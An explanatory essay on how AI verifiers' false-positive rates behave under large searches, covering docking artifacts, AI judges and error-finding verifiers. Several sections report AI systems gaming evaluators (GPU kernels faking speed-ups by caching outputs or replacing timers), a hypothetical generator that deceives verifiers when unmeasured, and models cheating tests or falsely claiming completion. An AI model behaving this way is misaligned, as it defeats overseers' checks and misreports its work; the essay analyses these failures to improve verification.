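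When a design can't be proved correct, an operator can still change the question that the verifier answers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which a language model proposes specific errors in a solution and the system then takes 16 votes on whether each proposed error is real. A specific claim can be much easier to check than a whole design. For example, a reviewer can test the claim that a program crashes on an empty list by running it on one.

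More votes make the verdict on each proposed error more reliable, up to a point, but they can't reveal errors the model never proposed. Finding more kinds of error takes a wider search. A proof of the right property would remove the need to cap generation, but this kind of check doesn't, because a design with no confirmed errors may still be bad.

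## Whether selected designs gather where the verifier errs

The calculations so far mostly treat the false-positive rate, f, as a fixed property of the verifier. But f also depends on which bad designs the verifier sees. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of a generator's wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Under that definition, a new generator can change f even if the verifier stays the same, because it makes different mistakes.

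The way an operator picks designs matters too. The formula for precision can be rewritten as

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)(f/τ))

so for a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of f to the true-positive rate, τ. What happens to the two rates depends on where the accepted designs come from:

| Source of the designs | What happens to f and τ |
|---|---|
| Random candidates that pass the verifier | Both stay at their measured values while the generator and the tasks stay the same |
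| The top of a ranking | Both fall as volume rises, because the cut-off rises, and precision depends on which falls faster |
| A search or training run that uses the verifier's scores | f rises as the generator makes more of the bad designs that the verifier accepts |
| A generator that aims to deceive | f can approach 100%, whatever its value for ordinary mistakes |

### Random candidates

Iyengar found that f rose as generators improved, while Stroebl and colleagues report a "false positive rate" that is higher for weaker models. Their rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong (one minus the precision), which differs from f, so the two findings need not conflict, although Iyengar describes his result as a replication of theirs.

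The two quantities can be far apart even for one model. In a theoretical model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues set the chance that the tests accept a wrong program at 25% for every task. They call a task easy if the model solves it in at least half of its attempts. Per 100 attempts, their numbers imply:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs, all of which pass | 87 | 13 |
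| Wrong programs that pass | 3 | 22 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass (f) | 25% | 25% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 4% | 63% |

On hard tasks, most accepted programs are wrong, although the tests are no worse at catching errors there. The same effect can explain at least part of a rise that Rao and colleagues found in mathematics, where human experts rejected 28% of accepted solutions after two attempts, 35% after three to four, and 49% after five to eight. Three people with doctorates in mathematics split 100 solutions from each group among themselves and judged them without knowing which group each came from. With samples of that size, the rise from 28% to 35% could be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is very unlikely to be.

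Rao and colleagues explain the trend with a constant f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong solution. If a problem yields its first accepted solution on attempt N, the chance that any one attempt passes can be estimated as 1/N. Some of that chance comes from false acceptances, and their share grows as the pass rate falls. With f at 5%, the estimated share of accepted solutions that are wrong is about 5% at two attempts, 16% at four and 37% at eight. At twenty attempts it reaches 100%, because false acceptances alone would account for the whole pass rate. These estimates are crude because one acceptance is weak evidence of a pass rate.

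The experts' figures may also overstate the problem for some kinds of design. The verifier in that experiment only compared final answers with a reference answer, so a solution it wrongly accepted must have either reached the reference answer by unsound reasoning or matched a faulty reference. Rao and colleagues give examples of both. Unsound reasoning invalidates a proof, but it doesn't affect whether a designed protein binds.

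Iyengar's result, by contrast, is a real change in f. He found almost the same pattern with ten models on a second set of programming tasks. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right, so they fail only on unusual inputs that a short test suite leaves out.

The operator can correct much of this if the verifier gives a score. Iyengar used 19 reward models (models trained to score outputs) to compare wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate pass mark for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. A test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so a team that moves to a stronger generator has to write more tests.

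### The top of a ranking

A simple model of a ranking treats each candidate's score as its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. Among candidates with score u, the average quality is then uσ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²). The highest of N scores averages m(N)√(σ_Q² + σ_E²), where m(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives

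average quality of the top candidate = m(N) × σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

For large N, m(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which is very slow but has no upper limit. If errors vary as much as quality does, half of the top candidate's apparent advantage is error however many designs are generated, and the other half is a real advantage that keeps growing with N.

The outcome is very different if large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The largest error among N candidates is then around the cube root of N, which is 100 for a million candidates, while the best true quality among them is only about 5. The top candidate will almost certainly rank first because of its error.

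Its score is also almost no evidence of quality. An error of 99 is only about 4% more likely than an error of 100, so a score of 100 hardly favours a quality of 1 over a quality of 0. More generally, if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/xᵃ, the average quality at a high score u is approximately (a + 1)σ_Q²/u, which shrinks as the score rises. With σ_Q set to 1, the top candidate's average quality is:

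| Candidates (N) | Normal errors (σ_E = 1) | Heavy-tailed errors (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4.3 | 0.004 |

A candidate chosen at random has an average quality of zero. With heavy-tailed errors, a small search improves on that, but nearly all of the improvement disappears when the search is very large. The rates f and τ become almost equal at a very high cut-off under these errors, so precision falls back to the base rate. With normal errors, f falls faster than τ as the cut-off rises, and precision approaches 100%.

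*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more general versions of both results for a model trained to raise such a score, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can reach arbitrarily high scores while true quality stays close to where it started, but if they are light-tailed and independent of quality, training can raise true quality without limit. Under some further technical conditions, the same contrast appears when an operator keeps only outputs that score above a high cut-off.

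The favourable result assumes that a verifier's errors are independent of a design's quality, which may not be true of real verifiers. For example, returning stored answers instead of computing them makes a program bad but also makes it score well, so the verifier's error is linked to the program's quality.

Even when errors are normally distributed, a more accurate score can improve the selected design far more than a larger search. If errors vary three times as much as quality, the highest-scoring of a million candidates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality. Selecting from only 15 candidates does equally well if errors vary half as much as quality.

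A team seldom knows how its verifier's errors are distributed, but it can measure how precision varies with the score. Iyengar proves that if an operator submits the top scorer, the chance of success approaches the precision at the very top of the scale as N rises, provided precision converges there. If the operator instead picks at random among accepted candidates, the chance of success approaches the average precision of everything accepted.

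Suppose that a verifier scores a million typical candidates from 0 to 100, with these results:

| Score | Good | Bad | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 80 to 95 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Below 80 | 990 | 986,910 | 0.1% |

Most candidates above 80 are good, but the few with the highest scores are mostly artifacts. The two ways of choosing then have these chances of success:

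| Candidates (N) | Random choice among scores of 80 or more | Top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 10% |

With up to a hundred candidates, the search rarely finds one that scores above 95, so the artifacts hardly matter. With 10,000, it usually finds at least one, and the top scorer is then more often bad than good. A team that tested its method on a hundred candidates would see no sign of the problem.

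Tests using real verifier scores have had mixed results. On a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On graduate-level science questions, the same method succeeded only about 43% of the time, slightly less often than a single verdict from an AI judge. Using a coding agent's recorded attempts at real software issues, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring patch worked better than applying any pass mark he tried when there were two or more attempts. These tests covered at most 64 candidates per task, so they provide no evidence about artifacts as rare as one in a thousand.

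Forecasts for larger searches depend heavily on the few highest scores. On the software issues, Iyengar's forecast for choosing the top scorer was about 5 points too high when he used the measured extremes of the score distribution, and about 7 points too low when he replaced them with a normal curve.

### Rare artifacts and large libraries

Suppose that one candidate in ten million is an artifact that outscores every real design, and that a team reviews either the top 100 or the top 1 in 100,000:

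| | 10 million candidates | 1 billion candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts, on average | 1 | 100 |
| Artifacts among the top 100 | 1 | about 100 |
| Designs in the top 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Artifacts as a share of those | 1% | 1% |

A team that reviews the top 100 designs spends one review on the artifact when there are ten million candidates. With a billion candidates, nearly all 100 reviews go to the artifact, even though the larger set also contains better real designs. Reviewing a fixed fraction of candidates keeps the artifact share at 1%, but it takes a hundred times as many reviews.

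If reviewers can recognise an artifact, the team can work down the list and stop once it has found enough real designs. To find 99 of them, it needs about 100 reviews at ten million candidates, about 199 at a billion, and about 1,100 at ten billion, compared with 100,000 for the fixed fraction at ten billion. The number of reviews still has to grow eventually, but only by as much as the number of artifacts does.

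Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, looked for this effect in drug docking. They docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of 100,000 or more to see how the best scores changed with library size. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size. The very best scores improved faster, and when the researchers inspected those molecules, they found artifacts.

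The artifacts differed from target to target. For the dopamine D4 receptor, they were mostly molecules in strained shapes. For the sigma-2 receptor, the program had underestimated the energy some molecules needed to leave the surrounding water. Others had the wrong electric charges or a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. When the team docked 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, over 98% of the top 100 had that last fault. That is at least one artifact for every 13 million molecules docked, close to the rate in the example above. Artifacts almost disappeared below rank 100,000.

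Lyu and colleagues also simulated the problem, varying the artifact rate and the library size. They drew ordinary molecules' scores from a normal distribution and artifacts' scores from distributions that placed them near the top. At any artifact rate, artifacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew. They concluded that a team able to test only a few hundred of the top-ranked molecules would start to run into trouble as libraries approached a billion. They noted that the problem would not arise if testing could grow in proportion to the library.

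Correcting the scoring program may not be enough, because testing before a screen uses far fewer molecules than the screen does and will usually miss a fault that affects one molecule in millions. A different fault may also appear with the next target. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest two remedies that don't require knowing what the artifacts look like.

One option is to spread the choices down the ranking. Instead of testing the top 100 molecules, the team tests 20 from each of five bands: ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and so on down to a million. In the simulation, this cut the artifact share for large libraries from 100% to between 25% and 50%. In the example above, the 100 artifacts at a billion candidates would fill only the top band, so 20 of the 100 tests would be wasted on them. If artifacts were a hundred times as common, they would fill the top three bands and waste 60 tests.

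Spreading the choices down the ranking loses few hits if the lower-ranked molecules are about as likely to bind as the top ones. Earlier laboratory tests support that assumption. They covered about 500 molecules each for the D4 and sigma-2 receptors, and hit rates levelled off above a certain score. But in the later campaign against the bacterial enzyme AmpC, hit rates kept improving as scores did. On a target like that, a team that picks lower down the list to avoid artifacts gives up real hits.

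The other remedy is to rescore the top-scoring molecules with a different program. That program may have artifacts too, but perhaps among different molecules. Neither remedy addresses the far more common molecules that the first program rates somewhat too highly. These are scattered throughout the ranking, much like the normal errors in the earlier model.

Large docking campaigns, such as the one against the cannabinoid receptor, have still succeeded. One likely reason is that teams filter and inspect their shortlists instead of testing whatever scores highest.

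### Designs searched or trained against the verifier

Choosing the best of N independent candidates can raise the chance of getting any particular design at most N-fold, because that design has to be among the N. If an artifact appears once in ten million attempts, choosing from 10,000 candidates will produce it at most 0.1% of the time.

A search that learns from its scores has no such limit, because an artifact that scores well can become a parent or a training example. If each round of retraining doubled an artifact's odds of appearing, one that started at one in ten million would have better than even odds after 24 rounds.

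Researchers noticed related problems soon after they began to use trained verifiers. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to choose among a language model's answers to mathematics word problems. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that optimising a system's outputs against a reward model can make its true performance worse, an effect now known as over-optimisation. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish that effect from their own result, in which the verifier's false positives limit success even though the generator never learns from the verifier.

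Since then, language models have begun to write programs whose evaluators they can influence directly. The best-documented examples are GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A faster kernel makes an AI model cheaper to run. An automatic evaluator checks that a kernel's output matches a reference program's, then measures the kernel's speed.

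In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that generated such kernels, but some of the results were false. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying what a kernel must do, Sakana's researchers later reported kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a standard benchmark, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some returned stored outputs for the test inputs, and others relied on assumptions about the numbers they would receive. The researchers excluded the affected tasks and built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. *Kernel Contracts* attributes the failure to a gap in the evaluation, in which kernels were tested only on input sizes used in the search. It recommends testing on other sizes too but does not claim that this would end the problem.

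Another fault in KernelBench shows that even a small gap in a verifier can let wrong designs pass. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports that the evaluator ran the reference program first and then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could therefore pass, because the correct values for the rest were already in that memory. The repair was to run the new kernel first.

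Such exploits are far more common than artifacts in docking. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents for exploiting the evaluator, or 14.5% of the total. The main types were:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the function that measures time | 134 | 3.3% |
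| Moving work to where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving a correct result and returning it during the timed run | 67 | 1.6% |

This rate counts only the exploits that the benchmark's checks caught. If exploits occurred independently at this rate and always appeared faster than legitimate kernels, the fastest of 15 submissions would be an exploit about 90% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since less precise arithmetic may give only a modest speed-up. A team that picks the fastest kernel could still run into this problem after a dozen attempts, while a docking team might not until it had screened millions of molecules.

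To compare its own kernels with Sakana's, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to filter the Sakana archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel listed as correct. If an automatic detector classified it as an exploit, or found that it only called standard library functions, they tried the next fastest, until the detector accepted one. This is the same procedure as working down a docking list past the artifacts. If the detector missed a trick in a fast kernel, the search would stop at that kernel and select it.

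Mathematical searches can also exploit errors in the verifier. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly edits a program to raise its score on a mathematical problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that it sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions. Some arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never fall below zero, a search can find one that is positive at every point checked but negative in between. Other loopholes arose because the evaluation relied partly on cheap, unreliable language models. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), from a separate project that used AlphaEvolve, describes apparently perfect scores that came from a weak set of tests or a fault in the scoring.

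Each of these repairs lowers f for one kind of bad design. If the search continues against the repaired verifier, the new top-scoring designs may include artifacts of another kind. An error rate measured before the search, or on designs found with an earlier version of the verifier, is therefore likely to be too low for the designs the search finally selects.

### Generators that aim to deceive

A generator that is trying to get a bad design accepted doesn't need to submit many designs. It can submit whichever bad design the verifier is most likely to accept, and the verifier's average error rate on ordinary mistakes puts no limit on its error rate for that design. If the generator can detect when a team is measuring the verifier, it can submit only ordinary mistakes during the measurement, which makes f look low. A random sample of past designs can't rule this out, however large it is, so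 the team needs people or other systems to search for bad designs that the verifier would accept.

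## Whether further checks catch new errors or repeat old ones

An operator with more computation for review can check each design again, but this helps only if the new checks catch bad designs that the earlier ones missed. If six checks each accept 12% of bad designs and their errors are independent, only about three in a million of them pass all six. If the checks all err on the same designs, the last five catch nothing that the first one missed.

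### A judge that makes the same mistake every time

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability, q, that a single call to an AI judge accepts it. A bad design with an obvious fault has a q near 0, and a persuasive bad one has a q near 1. Given q, repeated calls on the same candidate are independent. The false-positive rate, f, is the average of q over the bad designs, and the true-positive rate, τ, is the average over the good ones.

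If the operator makes k calls and follows the majority, the share of calls that accept a given design gets closer to its q as k grows. After very many calls, the majority accepts nearly every design with a q above one half and rejects nearly every design with a q below it. If the number of calls is odd, a design with a q of exactly one half has an even chance of being accepted. So f converges to the share of bad designs that the judge accepts more than half the time, plus half the share with a q of exactly one half, and this limit may be above zero.

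Take a judge that 30% of bad designs always fool and the rest never do. One call gives an f of 30%, and so does a majority of nine or nine thousand, because every call repeats the first. The table compares this judge with two others that also have an f of 30% on a single call:

| Bad designs | One call | Majority of 9 | Majority of very many | All 9 calls accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fool the judge 30% of the time | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.002% |
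| 30% always fool it, the rest never do | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Half fool it 60% of the time, the rest never do | 30% | 37% | 50% | 0.5% |

In the last row, voting raises the chance of fooling the judge from 60% to near certainty. Requiring all nine calls to accept would help, but it would also reject 37% of good designs if each call independently accepted 95% of them. In the middle row, no way of counting the votes helps.

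A different check can help even if it is worse than the judge. Out of 1,000 bad designs, the judge in the middle row accepts the same 300 no matter how many times the operator runs it. Adding a check that accepts half of all bad designs would cut the 300 to about 150, if its errors are independent of the judge's.

Extra calls can also change τ, the share of good candidates accepted. They lower precision only if they raise f, the share of bad candidates accepted, by a larger factor than τ. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of candidates are good. Of the bad ones, 60% each have a 75% chance of acceptance on each call, and the others are rarely accepted. Going from one call to very many raises f from 47% to 60%. If the judge accepts the same 90% of good candidates on every call, τ stays at 90% and precision falls from 56% to 50%. But if every good candidate has a 60% chance of acceptance on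 each call, τ rises from 60% to 100%, and precision rises from 46% to 53% despite the higher f.

### What eight AI judges agreed on

Iyengar tested the model on public verdicts from eight AI judges. The judges had assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to mathematics problems in MATH-500 and science questions in GPQA. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, so an answer's q was the share of judges that accepted it.

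A third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of 51%, that share would have been only about 15%. Using different models as judges therefore did not by itself make their errors independent.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | up by a factor of 1.05 | down by a quarter |
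| Right answers accepted | up by a factor of 1.03 | up by a factor of 1.07 |
| Questions on which precision fell | 61% | at most 14% |
| Average precision across questions | about 72% either way | 57% to 64% |
| Change in success, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

The extra calls helped on GPQA because a majority vote removes wrong answers that only a minority of the judges favored. The gain grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four to 4.8 with 64.

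Average error rates can exaggerate the benefit of more judging. The judges' accuracy on GPQA varied with the difficulty of the question. A forecast that applied the average rates to every question predicted a gain of 10 points from nine calls with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain. When Iyengar instead used the verdicts on the answers to each practice question, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

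### Searching for specific errors

Asking a more specific question is one way to get new information from the same model. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by Fan Nie, Haotian Ye and colleagues at Stanford, tests this most fully. Their system, OSVerify, is designed to save time for the human experts, who review everything it accepts.

Nie and colleagues set a limit on the share of good solutions that the verifier may reject, then try to reject as many bad ones as possible. They call the share of bad solutions rejected the true-negative rate, which is 1 − f. The average number of human reviews for each good design found is

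1 + (1 − p)f / (pτ)

which is the same as one divided by the precision. If one candidate in a thousand is good and the verifier rejects 5% of good designs, the workload is:

| Bad designs rejected | f | Human reviews per good design |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 106 |
| 99% | 1% | 12 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2 |

Even with a verifier that rejects 90% of bad designs, experts would read about 105 bad designs for every good one. Raising the rejection rate to 99% would save nine-tenths of their work.

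Repeated voting didn't produce that kind of improvement. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the rejection rate stayed at about 40% on one set of problems and 36% on another when the number of verdicts on each whole solution rose from 16 to 64.

OSVerify splits a solution into two parts and each part into two more, which gives up to seven overlapping passages, including the whole. For each passage, the model receives the full problem and solution and lists possible errors in that passage. It then votes 16 times on whether each proposed error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution. The system rejects the solution if any single error gets enough votes as a serious one.

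The researchers tested OSVerify without giving it reference solutions or a proof checker. Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from an American undergraduate competition, Hard2Verify has 200 solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to research-level problems. More than half of the solutions in each set are bad. With the loss of good solutions limited to 5%, the verifiers accepted these shares of the bad ones:

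| Verifier | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes on the whole solution | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training for the second step | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| gpt-5-mini, 16 votes on the whole solution | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

Without extra training, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b halved the number of bad solutions that reached the experts on the first two sets and cut it by a third on the research problems. When each method could use about 128,000 tokens (fragments of words) per solution on Putnam100, OSVerify accepted 14% of bad solutions and voting accepted 59%, so OSVerify's advantage did not come simply from using more computation. Adding the second step to two existing verifiers that also look for errors cut f on Hard2Verify from 21% to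 15% for one and from 10% to 6% for the other.

On Hard2Verify, extra training for the second step gave no benefit. That step already confirmed nearly all the serious errors it received, so in most of the bad solutions that still got through, the first step had not proposed a serious error.

The samples are small. Putnam100 has 50 good solutions and the other sets have 37 and 35, so a 5% limit allows the loss of two good solutions on Putnam100 and one on each of the others. When the researchers allowed no losses, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b could reject no bad solutions on Putnam100 before further training and rejected 86% afterward. They also chose the main voting thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring.

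A separate test avoided that last problem by setting the threshold on 100 other good solutions, with a target of wrongly rejecting 5% of good solutions. On Putnam100, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 bad solutions and wrongly rejected two of the 50 good ones, which is consistent with a true rate of wrongful rejection of up to about 14%. Whole-solution voting rejected nothing, because so many good solutions had been rejected in all 16 votes that no threshold could meet the 5% target.

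All the tests were in mathematics, and the researchers deliberately used models weaker than the best available. On Putnam100, the good solutions were official ones and the bad ones came from AI models, so a difference in style may have made them easier to tell apart. It is still unclear whether the method works for code changes or neural network layers, where a flaw may not be visible in the text.

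The researchers also used OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed, although the main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, on a long-standing conjecture in number theory, it found a mistake that human reviewers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed. These cases don't give an error rate, but the last one shows that a new kind of check can catch an error that repeated review missed.

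### Combining different verifiers

An operator can also combine many verifiers that differ in training and design. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe Weaver, a system that combined 33 AI judges and reward models. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of four benchmarks |
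|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The plain average of ten reward models did worse than taking the most common answer, so adding verifiers is not enough. Weaver drops verifiers that accept or reject almost everything and weights the rest unequally. When it didn't drop those verifiers, its average fell to 79%.

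To set the weights, Weaver has to estimate how accurate each verifier is from only five to ten labelled questions. It does this mainly by measuring how often pairs of verifiers agree. If verifiers i and j err independently, the chance that both accept an answer is

pτᵢτⱼ + (1 − p)fᵢfⱼ

Three verifiers give three equations of this kind, one for each pair, plus three more for how often each verifier accepts. These six equations are enough to estimate the verifiers' six unknown error rates. With more verifiers, the system estimates the rates that best fit all the pairs. But if two verifiers make the same mistakes, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy, and the system gives both too much weight.

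Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by τ/f. Suppose that 1% of candidates are good and that five judges each accept 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, so τ/f is 3. If the judges' errors are independent, a candidate that all five accept has a 71% chance of being good. If the five always give the same verdict, the chance is only 3%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found signs of shared errors. Combining up to 15 verifiers beat the best single one by as much as 8.5 percentage points, but each addition helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to correlated biases on hard questions. They also report an average correlation of about 0.03 between the verifiers' scores, which suggests the verifiers differ greatly. But an average over all pairs and all answers can be low even when most verifiers accept a particular group of wrong answers,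 and the eight judges in Iyengar's analysis came from the same project's data.

The GPQA result needs confirmation. Iyengar used combined scores released by the Weaver project and got a success rate of about 43% on GPQA, which is no better than taking the first answer and far below the 72% in the table. He drew at most 64 answers per question instead of 100, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. On MATH-500, his result roughly agrees with the table.

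Running all the verifiers on 100 answers to one question takes about 35 exaFLOPs, or 35 billion billion calculations. The researchers therefore trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and used about 1 exaFLOP, which is 97% less by those figures, although the researchers also report a 99.97% reduction. But a model trained to imitate Weaver will tend to repeat Weaver's mistakes, so running both would add little.

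### Errors that reviewers may share

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, often lacks the known right answers that researchers had in the mathematics tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that this makes automating it risky even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

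They imagine a developer deciding whether its next model is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goals. AI agents write ten papers, each giving evidence that the model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such models behave, the developer will be far too confident, even if it finds no error in any single paper.

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose the developer starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper halves those odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption, in which case they would have looked the same whether or not the model was scheming. The probability after ten papers is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers resting on the same assumption would barely change it.

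Bowkis and colleagues see three sources of shared error. The agents may have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers may have the same biases, and agents and reviewers may all use the same methods. They also expect the errors to be hard to see, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. A larger volume of papers also puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

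Reviewing a fixed number of papers doesn't solve this problem. An agent could select the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but the developer would then have to trust its selection.

The evidence for this argument is much weaker than the argument itself. Bowkis and colleagues cite false proofs that looked convincing, and tests in which models misbehaved on difficult work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents make serious errors, but not that different agents make the same ones, or that AI research contains more hidden errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The best evidence for shared errors comes from measurements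 like Iyengar's, which concern mathematics and science questions.

Successful experiments in automated alignment research don't settle this question either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. As the paper acknowledges, its results may not extend to the open-ended research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

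Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could test their argument. In one, a team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find the errors with help from other agents. Another would measure how well agents predict correlated events. They report no results from either experiment.

### Choosing a check that adds information

An operator can test whether a proposed check would catch new errors by running it on bad designs that the present checks have accepted. Suppose the new check accepts 30% of bad designs in general. If it also accepts about 30% of this collection, its errors are largely independent of those the present checks make, but if it accepts 85%, it mostly repeats their errors.

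Finding those 100 bad designs means auditing about 2,000 accepted designs at random, if 5% of them are bad. Audits on that scale are feasible for code changes but not for neural network layers that each need a large training run. Teams that can't run such audits have to judge from how a further check works whether it is likely to fail on the same designs as earlier checks.

Asking the same judge again can reduce only the random part of its error. A different AI model may do better, but the eight judges show that models can share many mistakes. Changing the method of checking is more promising, because a program that reads a code change and one that runs it on new inputs have different weaknesses, as do two docking programs that calculate a molecule's fit differently.

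Gathering new evidence can help more than reviewing the old evidence again. A team might learn more by training a large model, for instance, than by rechecking a small model's results. Physical tests have their own errors, but these rarely have the same cause as a screening program's errors. In the smallest cannabinoid-receptor campaign, for example, laboratory tests rejected most of the molecules that the docking program and the researchers had selected.

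Human audits can also find mistakes that automatic checks have in common. In the study by Rao and colleagues, experts rejected about four times as many solutions as the AI judge did, though stricter standards may explain some of the difference. The audits should sample designs at random, because a sample chosen using the automatic checks will tend to leave out the designs they wrongly pass.

An audit adds little if the reviewers miss the same errors as the checks, which is especially a risk when developers have trained the generator to win human approval. A team can test for this by planting known errors among the designs and counting how many the reviewers find. But the planted errors have to resemble the ones the generator makes, and the team may not know what those look like.
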